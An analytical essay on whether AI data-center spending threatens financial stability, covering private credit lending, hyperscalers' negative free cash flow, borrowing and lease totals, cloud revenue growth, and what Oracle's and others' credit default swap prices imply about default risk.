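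If a lender loses 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults, an extra 0.1 point covers only about one additional default a year for every 600 loans. Aldasoro and colleagues saw a conflict between these ordinary loan terms and the high prices of AI shares, which implied enormous future profits. They concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk, or shareholders overestimating the cash that AI would bring in.

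Furman can reply that these figures are old and cover a broad group of companies in AI, big data and cloud computing. The companies that worry people most have since had to pay much more. He can also point out that six percentage points is already a lot to charge, which gave the funds some protection against defaults even if they had not singled out AI.

Newer evidence gives him less support. The July BIS bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) examined BDC loans to software companies, whose products AI might replace. The BDCs had lent them about $115 billion, a fifth of all their lending, but charged no extra for that risk. Spreads, the extra interest lenders charge for risk, had also narrowed, leaving less income to cover losses. The bulletin notes, as Furman does, that low leverage may limit the damage, and adds that much of the lending has collateral. It also found that a few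 large BDCs had lent to many of the same companies.

The market for ordinary company bonds also looked calm. In April, Hanson put the spread on bonds rated B, a risky grade, at 3.6 percentage points. It had been that low only once before in 30 years, from 2004 to 2006. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve found in November that spreads on corporate bonds were still below their long-run median. So although 87% of respondents to the Fed's autumn survey named AI as a risk, investors were mainly nervous about some AI companies, and few corporate borrowers were paying unusually large spreads because of AI.

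Furman's argument depends on lenders being nervous before they lend. CoreWeave issued its bonds with a 9.6% interest rate, and their yield rose to 15% only because their price later fell. If such a bond had five years left, it would cost about 82 cents on the dollar. A new buyer would get 15% for taking the risk, but the original lender, who was not nervous enough, would still get 9.6% and have lost 18% on paper. That lender has at least learned of the risk gradually and can prepare for a default, which would have been a much greater shock if the bond still traded at full price.

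Hanson thinks lenders tend to become too confident about new kinds of debt. They judge the chance of default by how often borrowers have defaulted recently. When few have defaulted, lenders offer cheap loans, and struggling companies use them to repay old debt. This keeps defaults low, so lenders feel they were right. Meanwhile, companies borrow more, and bad luck can eventually bankrupt many of them at once. New kinds of debt make this mistake easier because they have no bad years on record. Lenders have hardly seen how loans against AI data centers perform in a recession.

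He also worries that the bond market is no longer a good warning signal. Over 15 years, many of the riskiest companies have moved from junk bonds to private credit and other loans. The remaining bonds are safer, so their low spreads may show little about the companies that left.

### Borrowing that nobody can see

Furman's comparison depends on knowing how much the holders of AI debt have borrowed. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), the Federal Reserve lacks good data on where leverage and maturity risk sit. Since 2008, it has invested heavily in understanding banks and mortgages, and much less in private markets.

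A fund that looks cautious can be part of a longer chain of borrowing. Suppose a vehicle buys a $100 million data center with $10 million from its owners and a $90 million loan from a fund, which borrowed half of that $90 million from a bank. If the fund could recover the data center's full market value, that value would have to fall by 55% before the bank lost anything. If the fund's investors also borrowed half of what they put in, outside lenders would have supplied $67.5 million in total, and some could lose money after a fall of about a third. That is still much safer than leverage of 30 to 1, but each extra layer of borrowing removes some of the protection.

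The losses could also come at the same time. Schmedders points out in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (2026) that different AI deals can depend on the same customer. A fund that has lent to ten data centers may seem well diversified, but if one AI company rents them all, the fund has in effect made one large loan. The AAA mortgage bonds had a similar flaw, because all the homeowners depended on house prices. Low leverage would still help the fund survive, but lenders can't price this risk sensibly unless they know who the final customers are. The European Central Bank adds in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge.

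An article on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, objects that bond markets, investment vehicles and other nonbank lenders now supply more credit than banks do. Strong banks are therefore less reassuring than they once were. This was already a problem in 2008, because Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG were not ordinary deposit banks. Furman's low figure for BDC leverage partly answers the objection, but hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since 2013. If they used AI debt as collateral for short-term loans, they would recreate part of the chain he says is missing.

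Furman himself warns that the risks are growing. The five biggest AI spenders now spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate on capital expenditure. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that expenditure in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. EconoTimes reports that seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by mid-2026. In the conversation Krugman published in November, the economist Jared Bernstein said leverage had not been much of a worry when he first wrote about an AI bubble in October 2025, but had since become one.

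### When nervous lenders stop lending

The most awkward objection, which also applies to Authers, is that fear can cause defaults when companies need new loans to repay old ones. Hanson's account of overconfident lenders also works in reverse, because lenders who come to expect more defaults refuse to refinance companies that might otherwise have survived.

Longer loans slow the loss of funding when lenders refuse to renew. Private credit loans to AI companies total about $200 billion and last 4.7 years on average. If their due dates are spread evenly, about $43 billion falls due each year. If every lender refused to renew, the companies would need to find that much in the first year, while a firm that had borrowed $200 billion overnight might need to find all of it the next morning.

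Private lenders can also renegotiate more freely than thousands of scattered bondholders. Suppose a fund has lent $6 billion for a half-built data center that needs another $4 billion. Unfinished, it would sell for $2 billion, so the fund would lose $4 billion if it stopped. Finished, it would be worth $8 billion. Lending the other $4 billion would limit the fund's total loss to $2 billion, so a sensible lender would keep going even if it was nervous.

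But the fund needs $4 billion to do so, and its own investors may want their money back. *A Private Credit Veteran Warns* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley had capped withdrawals at 5% from a $7 billion private credit fund, and that Apollo was again limiting withdrawals from one of its own funds. In November, the Federal Reserve found that BDCs were still restricting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than coming in. These limits keep the funds from having to sell loans in a hurry, but they don't bring in new money.

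If private lenders pull back, banks might have to lend in their place. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS article, explains that banks provide funding lines to the vehicles that borrow for data centers. Vehicles that struggle to refinance their debts could turn to the banks. Well-capitalized banks can probably afford to help, though they may then lend less to other customers. Hanson treats such a credit crunch as a separate danger from a systemic crisis, because it can slow the economy even if the main banks and insurers stay solvent.

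## Whether the companies can pay for data centers from their own cash

For most of the past decade, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid for their data centers out of their own earnings, so they had little to fear from nervous lenders. Authers thought this was becoming less true, citing mainly Alphabet's $6 billion cash shortfall and the 90% fall in Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026.

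Both figures are accurate. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $5.85 billion in the second quarter, according to Montti's *Alphabet Q2 Earnings Show $5.85 Billion Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Reuters' *Meta Cash Flow Craters As Zuckerberg Doubles Down On AI Spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet had never before had a quarter of negative free cash flow, and that Meta's free cash flow fell 91% from a year earlier, from $8.55 billion to $784 million.

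Meta's operations generated $31.86 billion in cash during the quarter, according to the accounts it published on 29 July (Meta, 2026). It spent $31.08 billion on capital expenditure, which left $0.78 billion. The capital expenditure included $30.12 billion for property and equipment and $0.96 billion in payments on finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Operating cash flow had grown 25% in a year, while capital expenditure had grown 83%.

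Meta also paid unusually little income tax during the quarter, $1.5 billion compared with $5.1 billion a year earlier. If it had paid $5.1 billion again, its free cash flow would have been about minus $2.9 billion.

Authers also writes that "cash cushions" were running out. Meta's cash and easily sold securities grew from $81.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $90.3 billion in June, because it sold $24.9 billion of bonds in the second quarter and put most of the money into securities. But its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion over the same six months. Meta could still have repaid all its bonds in June with almost $7 billion left over, down from about $23 billion at the end of 2025.

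### Why profit can rise while cash disappears

Meta reported a profit of $15.8 billion for the same quarter. It spent $31.1 billion on capital expenditure, but in calculating its profit it subtracted only $6.4 billion for *depreciation*, which spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Most of that charge was for things it had bought in earlier years.

Over several years, the gap between profit and free cash flow can grow and then reverse. Suppose a company starts with no equipment, and everything it buys lasts five years. Ignoring taxes and interest, its accounts might look like this, in billions of dollars:

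| Year | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Depreciation | Profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 125 | 80 | 26 | 99 | 45 |
| 3 | 160 | 130 | 52 | 108 | 30 |
| 4 | 205 | 210 | 94 | 111 | −5 |
| 5 | 205 | 100 | 114 | 91 | 105 |

Profit rises every year until the fourth, when the company runs short of cash. In the fifth year, its business stops growing and it cuts its spending by more than half. It has plenty of cash, but its profit falls because it is still deducting the cost of equipment it bought during the boom. A shareholder who looks only at profit would notice the trouble a year late, just as the company's lenders were becoming less worried.

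The real companies still have a lot of depreciation to record. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. If it kept spending at that rate, depreciation would eventually rise to about $51 billion a quarter. With no growth in revenue, that would turn its quarterly operating profit of $40.6 billion into a loss of about $2 billion. How soon this would happen depends on how long the chips last.

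Profits at these companies also include gains and losses on shares they own. These don't change the companies' cash until they sell the shares, so lenders can't count on the gains for interest payments. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, but its net income fell 24%, largely because of an $8.7 billion loss on such holdings (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Amazon's profit a year earlier included $9.5 billion of gains on its stake in Anthropic.

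### The third quarter of 2026

The next set of results was worse. Meta's free cash flow turned negative, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Amazon's was also negative over the 12 months to September, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports another shortfall at Oracle. Microsoft was the exception, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) reports a widening divide among the big spenders. The table's last column shows how much less each company would have had to spend to avoid a shortfall. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

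| Company | Period | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July to September | 51.4 | −9.1 | 24.5 | 18% |
| Amazon | 12 months to September | 210.7 | −42.4 | 14.8 | 20% |
| Meta | July to September | 34.9 | −2.1 | 10.6 | 6% |
| Microsoft | July to September | 45.2 | Positive | 25.7 | None |
| Oracle | June to August | 28.5 | −5.4 | −0.4 | 19% |

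Data centers were only part of the reason for Alphabet's shortfall. Rijo calculates that changes in items such as unpaid customer bills and inventory used up $17.4 billion of cash, whereas they had added $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without these changes, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Alphabet has begun to sell its own AI chips as complete systems, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Some of the cash may come back when Alphabet sells the inventory and customers pay their bills.

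Oracle's shortfall is small relative to its spending partly because customers pay in advance. It spent $28.5 billion in the quarter and was short by $5.4 billion, so its operating cash flow was about $23 billion, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. In its September earnings call, Oracle said some customers prepay or bring their own hardware, so it expects to pay no more than $70 billion, net, of the $90 billion to $95 billion of capital expenditure planned for its financial year. Oracle doesn't have to borrow the money customers prepay, but it will have to provide the service later without being paid again.

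Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes equipment on finance leases, which it pays for over several years. This makes its free cash flow look better relative to a company that buys everything outright, though ifeng (凤凰网) reports that leases made up a smaller share of Microsoft's spending than before. About 75% of that spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier.

The last column shows that Meta could have balanced its books by spending 6% less, and even Amazon by spending a fifth less. These cuts would be harder than they look because the companies have already promised much of the money. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's accounts, some running past 2031. Oracle has contracts to build data centers for OpenAI, so it can't cut back without letting down its most important customer.

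For now, the companies plan to spend more. Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its 2026 plan. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last quarter, compared with $35 billion in the third. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025.

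### How the spare cash ran out

In 2024, the five biggest AI spenders spent about half of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure. Furman finds that the share was 95% over the most recent four quarters. It rose throughout that period, so it had probably passed 100% by the end.

The research institute Epoch AI had predicted something similar from the growth rates alone. Using the accounts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, it found that operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%. Each year, the share of cash that went on capital expenditure therefore grew by a factor of 1.70 / 1.23, or about 1.38. At that rate, a share of one half reaches 100% after

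ln 2 / ln 1.38 ≈ 2.1 years.

Counting from the middle of 2024, that comes to the third quarter of 2026, which is also when Epoch AI expected the companies' spending to overtake the cash their businesses bring in. If both trends continued for another year, the companies would spend $138 for every $100 their businesses brought in and would need to find the other $38 elsewhere. Epoch AI stresses that it was only extending past trends. It did not model how much extra cash the new data centers might bring in.

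The trends were too optimistic for individual companies. Epoch AI's method projected that Alphabet would cross the line in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Alphabet crossed it three quarters early and Meta a year early.

Professional forecasters did much worse. In December 2025, analysts at Bank of America predicted that the five companies would spend $632 billion on capital expenditure in 2029 (Ma, 2025, *AI hyperscalers have room for 'elevated debt issuance'*). They expected operating cash flow to reach $1.1 trillion by then, leaving almost $470 billion to spare, and only Oracle to have negative free cash flow in the meantime.

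Less than two months later, according to LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*, analysts' estimates for 2026 alone had passed $600 billion. By July, FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected the companies to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. The companies' own plans for the calendar year added up to almost $800 billion, including finance leases and spending that customers had paid for in advance. They were about to exceed the 2029 forecast three years early.

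Bank of America's forecast for cash has been much more accurate. It implied that operating cash flow would grow about 18% a year, less than the 23% Epoch AI measured. The bank's mistake was to expect capital expenditure to grow only 12% a year, when FactSet expected growth of more than 80% in 2026. The companies' existing businesses did well, but managers chose to spend far more than the bank had expected, which fits the race Shvets describes.

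FactSet expected free cash flow in 2026 to be close to zero or negative for every company except Alphabet and Microsoft. But Alphabet's was about minus $5 billion over the first nine months. To end the year at zero, Alphabet would need at least $68 billion of operating cash flow in the last quarter, compared with about $52 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

The rating agency S&P has pushed back its forecast for when the companies' cash flow will recover. In a report from earlier in 2026, described in The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, S&P expected the recovery to start in 2027 or 2028. By August, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expected the five companies and SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents out data center capacity, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery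 until 2029. S&P has also admitted that it underestimated Oracle's spending. According to PPC Land, it now expects Oracle to be short by nearly $42 billion in the financial year that ends in May 2027, up from its previous forecast of $24 billion.

The 2029 date depends on S&P's assumption that revenue will grow faster in 2028 while capital expenditure grows more slowly. Forecasters have so far predicted the recovery too early each time, so it may come after 2029. But the companies could bring it forward by building less.

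### How much the companies have borrowed

According to Authers' column, the hyperscalers borrowed $125 billion in 2025 and were expected to borrow more than $200 billion in 2026. The column doesn't say who made these estimates or what kinds of debt they include. Other counts differ widely:

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor Perspectives | Hyperscalers' borrowing, with no further definition | $125 billion in 2025, more than $200 billion expected in 2026 |
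| S&P, in The DESK | Debt that American hyperscalers issued directly | $70 billion in 2025, $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026 |
| FactSet | Increase in the five companies' total debt | About $157 billion in the year to mid-2026 |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds | More than $305 billion forecast for 2026 |
| The Globe and Mail | Debt that the five companies used for capital expenditure | About $570 billion in 2026 |

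Some of the differences come from whether a count subtracts repayments. If a company sells $30 billion of bonds and uses $10 billion to repay old ones, it has issued $30 billion of debt but owes only $20 billion more. S&P counts all the debt issued, while FactSet subtracts repayments. FactSet gives its figure as 32% of capital expenditure, so the $157 billion is 32% of the roughly $490 billion the companies spent over the year.

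Counts can also leave out debt that a company doesn't issue in its own name. S&P's figure covers direct issuance, so it should exclude debt issued by special purpose vehicles like the one behind Meta's Hyperion data center. That may be why the figure is lower than the $93 billion of bonds Ren counted for the five companies by early November 2025. The Globe and Mail's figure is so much higher than the others that it probably includes more than ordinary bonds and loans.

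The BIS figure of just over $200 billion for private credit is not comparable with Authers' number for 2026, because the BIS counts loans to AI-related companies of all sizes, including loans from earlier years.

Authers' estimate of $200 billion for 2026 now looks low. By S&P's count, the companies raised more than half of that in the first three months of the year, which was also more than they raised in all of 2025. They kept borrowing after that, with Alphabet alone selling $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter.

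The companies also sold shares. In June, Alphabet announced a sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. FactSet notes that about $40 billion is mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, and the rest is for general purposes such as AI. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from bonds and shares, more than four times its cash shortfall. It was evidently raising money for later use while investors were still willing to provide it.

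The borrowing totals from S&P and FactSet don't include leases. Suppose a company needs a data center that costs $15 billion. Building it reduces the company's free cash flow by $15 billion during construction. Leasing it for 15 years at $1.6 billion a year reduces free cash flow by only $1.6 billion in the first year, but costs $24 billion in total. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease commitments that the five companies have not yet recorded on their balance sheets. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years worth almost three times its planned capital expenditure for the current financial year. Rent comes out of operating cash flow, so these leases will keep reducing free cash flow even after construction slows.

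Most of the companies can easily afford their existing debts. FactSet puts the total at about $700 billion. At 5% interest, this would cost $35 billion a year, or about 6% of the $577 billion of operating cash flow that Bank of America estimated for 2025. Four of the five companies owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings. 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) puts Oracle's debt at $125 billion and notes that the company has less cash and a lower credit rating than its big cloud rivals.

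Authers is therefore right that the companies can no longer pay from their own cash for everything they want to build, but four of them are still far from defaulting on their debts.

### Whether customers will bring in enough

In the end, the new data centers have to earn enough to pay for themselves. Demand for cloud computing, which includes the rental of AI chips, has grown extraordinarily fast:

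| Business | Quarterly revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Oracle's cloud infrastructure | $7.4 billion | 121% |

These businesses also make money. In a year, operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion at Google Cloud and from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon (2026) describes AWS's growth as its fastest in nearly five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

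If the companies spend $700 billion in one year on chips and buildings that last six years on average, and their investors want a 7% return, they need to earn roughly $147 billion a year, after running costs, for six years. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, they need roughly $245 billion of extra revenue each year.

The four cloud businesses together took in about $43 billion more in their latest quarters than a year earlier, or about $173 billion at a yearly rate. This is less than $245 billion, but some of the spending supports Google's search engine and Meta's advertising, so cloud revenue doesn't have to justify all of it. However, the $173 billion also includes some revenue unrelated to AI, as well as Google Cloud's sales of chip systems, which customers may not repeat every year. Revenue is growing on roughly the scale needed to justify one year of spending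 at the 2026 level. But the companies plan to spend even more in 2027, and they will need more new revenue to justify each further year of spending.

Meta has no cloud business, so it has to earn back what it spends on data centers through advertising. Its advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, to $63.1 billion. In July, FactSet discussed reports that Meta might rent out spare computing power. Renting it out could bring in cash quickly, because AI companies are short of chips, but it also suggests that Meta has built more than it needs for itself.

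Contracts for future work make the outlook seem safer, but their value depends on whether customers can pay. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) puts Microsoft's backlog of signed business contracts at $677 billion, up 73% in a year, and Oracle's is $664 billion. Oracle expects to turn about half of its backlog into revenue within three years, or more than $110 billion a year, compared with the total revenue of at least $90 billion it forecasts for the current financial year. FactSet warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Globe and Mail calls both labs "financially fragile" because they need to keep raising money and their products compete with free models.

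OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in early December, according to the report Yardeni mentions. That is slightly less than Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter alone. In 2025, OpenAI signed a contract to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, or $60 billion a year on average. It can't pay that from its current revenue, even if it spends nothing on anything else, so it needs either rapid growth or investors who will cover the difference.

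This is why the reported shortfall matters to lenders. If $50 billion is almost 20% below OpenAI's fourth-quarter target, the target was about $62 billion. A shortfall of $12 billion a year is small compared with the hyperscalers' spending, but OpenAI's revenue had also stopped growing for two months. Anthropic may have been doing better. It put its revenue at $14 billion a year in February 2026, but it had been growing about tenfold a year, so its December revenue is hard to estimate from that figure.

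The consequences depend on where OpenAI's missing customers went. If they switched to Anthropic or to Google's Gemini, other companies would still need the computing power, and Google and Amazon, which both rent chips to Anthropic, might even gain. If customers were buying less AI altogether, every hyperscaler would have built too much. Alphabet could then rely on Google Services, its search and advertising division, which earned $39 billion in the third quarter, before the new data centers had to earn back any of their cost. Oracle would be in difficulty either way, because it borrowed to build data centers for OpenAI and would have to find another tenant.

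## What the price of default insurance shows

Authers calls default swaps the "crucial" indicators to watch, because they become more expensive as investors worry more about a company's debts. When he wrote his column in late July, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost about 2.1% a year. By 4 December it cost a record 3.85%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. The last jump followed news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target.

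### Who buys and sells the insurance

Many buyers of default insurance already have money at stake. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks were buying swaps on Oracle because they had made construction loans linked to the company. Suppose a bank has lent $500 million for a data center that Oracle will rent. If Oracle stops paying rent, the borrower will probably default on the loan, so the bank insures $200 million of Oracle's debt to recover part of the loss.

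Other buyers use Oracle's swaps to hedge against the AI boom or bet against it. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) describes the swaps as the market's preferred way to do either, because Oracle has a weaker credit rating than Microsoft or Alphabet and has deals with many other AI companies. Someone who fears that OpenAI will run out of money can buy insurance on Oracle, which is building data centers for it. The price of Oracle's swaps therefore partly reflects fear about AI in general.

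The sellers are mainly banks, hedge funds and other investment funds. They collect the yearly payment and hope the company survives. Selling the insurance is much like lending to Oracle, except that the seller pays nothing unless Oracle defaults. If it does, dealers hold an auction to value the defaulted bonds, and the seller pays the difference between that value and their face value. After Lehman Brothers failed, the auction valued its bonds at just under 9 cents on the dollar, so sellers paid more than 91 cents for every dollar insured.

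### How the price affects borrowing costs

A company pays more to borrow when its swaps become expensive, because investors can take the same risk in either market. If five-year government bonds pay 4.6%, an investor can buy one, sell insurance on Oracle for 3.85% a year, and earn 8.45% in total. That investor has little reason to lend to Oracle for less. On 4 December, Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%.

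Higher interest leaves a company with less cash to repay its debts. That makes a default more likely, which raises the price of insurance again. Authers describes this as the vicious cycle of 2008.

The cycle is slow for Oracle because it still pays the old, lower rates on bonds it sold before 2026. Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*, puts Oracle's interest bill at $1.4 billion for the quarter to August, 55% more than a year earlier. That is about 4.5% a year on its $125 billion of debt. Borrowing the $42 billion that S&P expects it to need this financial year would cost about $3.6 billion a year in interest at 8.47%, compared with $1.9 billion at 4.5%. Oracle can afford the extra $1.7 billion, but high rates would hurt it much more if they lasted for years, because it would then have to replace its old bonds at the new rates too.

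### From a price to the odds of default

Suppose a seller insures $100 of debt and lenders would recover $40 in a default. The seller then loses $60 if the company defaults. To break even, the yearly payment has to equal that loss multiplied by the chance of a default in any one year. This gives the rule that traders use:

yearly default rate ≈ price ÷ (1 − recovery rate).

Traders usually assume a recovery rate of 40%. Oracle's price of 3.85% then implies a default rate of 3.85% ÷ 0.6, or about 6.4% a year. Multiplying by five gives 32%, which is too high, because a company that defaults in the first year can't default again in the second. The standard formula allows for this:

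1 − e^(−0.064 × 5) ≈ 27%,

where e is about 2.718. The price therefore implies a chance of slightly more than one in four that Oracle will default by December 2031. As a check, Duprey reports that CoreWeave's price of 13.14% implies a 68% chance of default within five years, and this formula gives 67%.

The same rule can convert a default risk back into a price. Authers writes that Oracle's default risk "exceeds 16%", citing a calculation by Jitesh Kumar of Société Générale, but doesn't say over what period. If Kumar meant five years and assumed a 40% recovery, the price must have been about 210 basis points. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) put it at 212 in late July, so five years is a reasonable assumption. A 16% risk over one year would require a price of about 1,050 basis points, far above anything Oracle has reached.

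The answer depends heavily on the recovery rate. For Oracle's price on 4 December, the rule gives:

| Assumed recovery | Implied default rate per year | Implied risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 27% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 38% |

Because the price is the same in every row, a better recovery goes with a higher risk of default. If sellers lose less on each default, they would charge the same price only if they expected more defaults.

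### Why the true odds are probably lower

Sellers of default insurance charge more than they expect to lose. Suppose the true chance that Oracle defaults is 3% a year and lenders would lose 60% of their money. A seller who insures $100 of debt then loses $1.80 a year on average but collects $3.85. The other $2.05 is payment for taking the risk. Sellers ask for a lot because Oracle is most likely to default in an AI bust, when their other investments will probably be losing money too.

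For this reason, 李 (2026), in *AI债务风险骤升*, warns that default odds calculated from swap prices, such as CoreWeave's, are usually well above the true odds. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) also cautions that a higher price does not mean a default is imminent. In the past, only about 2% to 3% of companies with Oracle's credit rating defaulted within five years. That is probably too low for Oracle, since few of those companies spent more than their revenue on new buildings and equipment, as Oracle did last quarter. Its true risk is probably between 3% and 27%.

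The price can also rise because more people need insurance. According to Treasury & Risk, investors traded about $9.2 billion of Oracle swaps in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million in the same period a year earlier. Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) suggested that such trading might simply show that investors were buying more AI debt and hedging it. If several banks want insurance at once and few investors want to sell it, the price rises even when Oracle's prospects haven't changed.

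This matters more for the other companies, whose swaps hardly anyone traded until recently. Around the end of 2025, IFR, a magazine about capital markets, counted $14.1 billion of outstanding contracts on Oracle, $915 million on Alphabet, $627 million on Meta, $271 million on CoreWeave and $35 million on Nvidia. Nvidia's market was then so small that a single fund buying protection could move the price.

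The price of insuring SpaceX's debt, for example, is hard to explain by the risk of default alone. On 25 November it was 2.96% a year, which implies a 22% chance of default within five years. But Duprey reports that SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash and $65.5 billion in total liabilities in its first quarter as a public company, so it could have paid everyone it owed and kept $28 billion. Lenders may expect SpaceX to spend the cash, since its capital expenditure was $18.4 billion in that quarter alone. Even so, it would have plenty of time to cut its spending before the cash ran out.

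Bond investors disagree about whether they are now paid enough for the risk. Robert Cohen of the bond manager DoubleLine, which had warned of an AI bubble, told reporters in late November that prices reflected the dangers and that the debt was worth buying. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring, agreed that the debt was better value than before but thought prices had not yet settled.

### The average hyperscaler

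Kumar also calculated that five years ago hyperscalers had, on average, only a third of the default risk of an ordinary investment-grade company. By July 2026 their average risk was about 80% higher than that of such a company. If the average company's risk had stayed at 4%, the average hyperscaler's would have risen from 1.3% to 7.2%.

Authers acknowledges that Oracle significantly inflates this average. He doesn't give the figures needed to exclude it, but a rough estimate can assume that the group consists of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, weighted equally. With an average risk of 7.2%, the five risks add up to 36%. Oracle accounts for 16 of those points, so the other four average 5%. That makes them 25% riskier than the ordinary company, compared with 80% for all five.

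If the ordinary company's risk is 3% instead of 4%, the other four are slightly safer than average. The 4% figure is probably more accurate, because the main index of default swaps on American investment-grade companies has rarely fallen below 45 basis points since the 2008 crisis, a level that implies a 3.7% risk over five years. So the other four had probably lost their old advantage by July, but most of the alarming 80% came from Oracle.

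The figure for five years ago is less reliable. Wealth Professional's *Investors love the AI upside and pay up to guard the downside* cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that demand for swaps on highly rated American companies had been "thin to non-existent" earlier in 2025. The research firm Bespoke, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026), found that most of the largest companies had no traded swaps until late 2025. Kumar must therefore have based the earlier figure largely on something other than swap trades, such as bond yields, a model, or quotes at which almost nobody traded. The hyperscalers have certainly become riskier borrowers, since they used to pay for their data centers from their own cash, but nobody can say precisely how much riskier.

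### Prices from July to December

The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default almost tripled in a year. Cooper, reporting for Reuters, put it at 139 basis points on 11 December 2025, after disappointing results. By late November 2026 it was 371 basis points, which 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) describes as almost twice the 2008 level. That implies a price of just under 200 basis points in the 2008 crisis. The last column assumes a 40% recovery rate.

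| Date | Price of insuring Oracle for five years, in basis points | Implied risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Record in 2008 | Just under 200 | 15% |
| 11 December 2025 | 139 | 11% |
| 17 July 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Late July 2026 | 212 | 16% |
| 14 October 2026 | 288 | 21% |
| 24 November 2026 | 356 | 26% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |

In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. The following week, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap and powerful AI model, and investors began to doubt how much renting out computing power could earn. The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default closed at a record high that Friday, 赵 reported in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. SpaceX's bonds fell until they yielded about as much as junk bonds, according to Fortune (2026).

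Authers wrote at a tense moment, but the larger increase in the price of default insurance came later. Duprey reports that the price for Oracle rose 73% in the three months to 25 November, when it reached 377. It must have been about 218 in late August, hardly higher than when the column appeared.

CoreWeave was the first to come under severe pressure in the autumn. On 14 October, high inflation figures briefly pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.3%, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 15%. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's credit default swaps had passed 1,000 basis points and that its 2032 bonds were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026), the bond analyst John Atkins said investors disliked risky borrowing that companies would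 have to refinance "at punishingly high rates". CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology companies.

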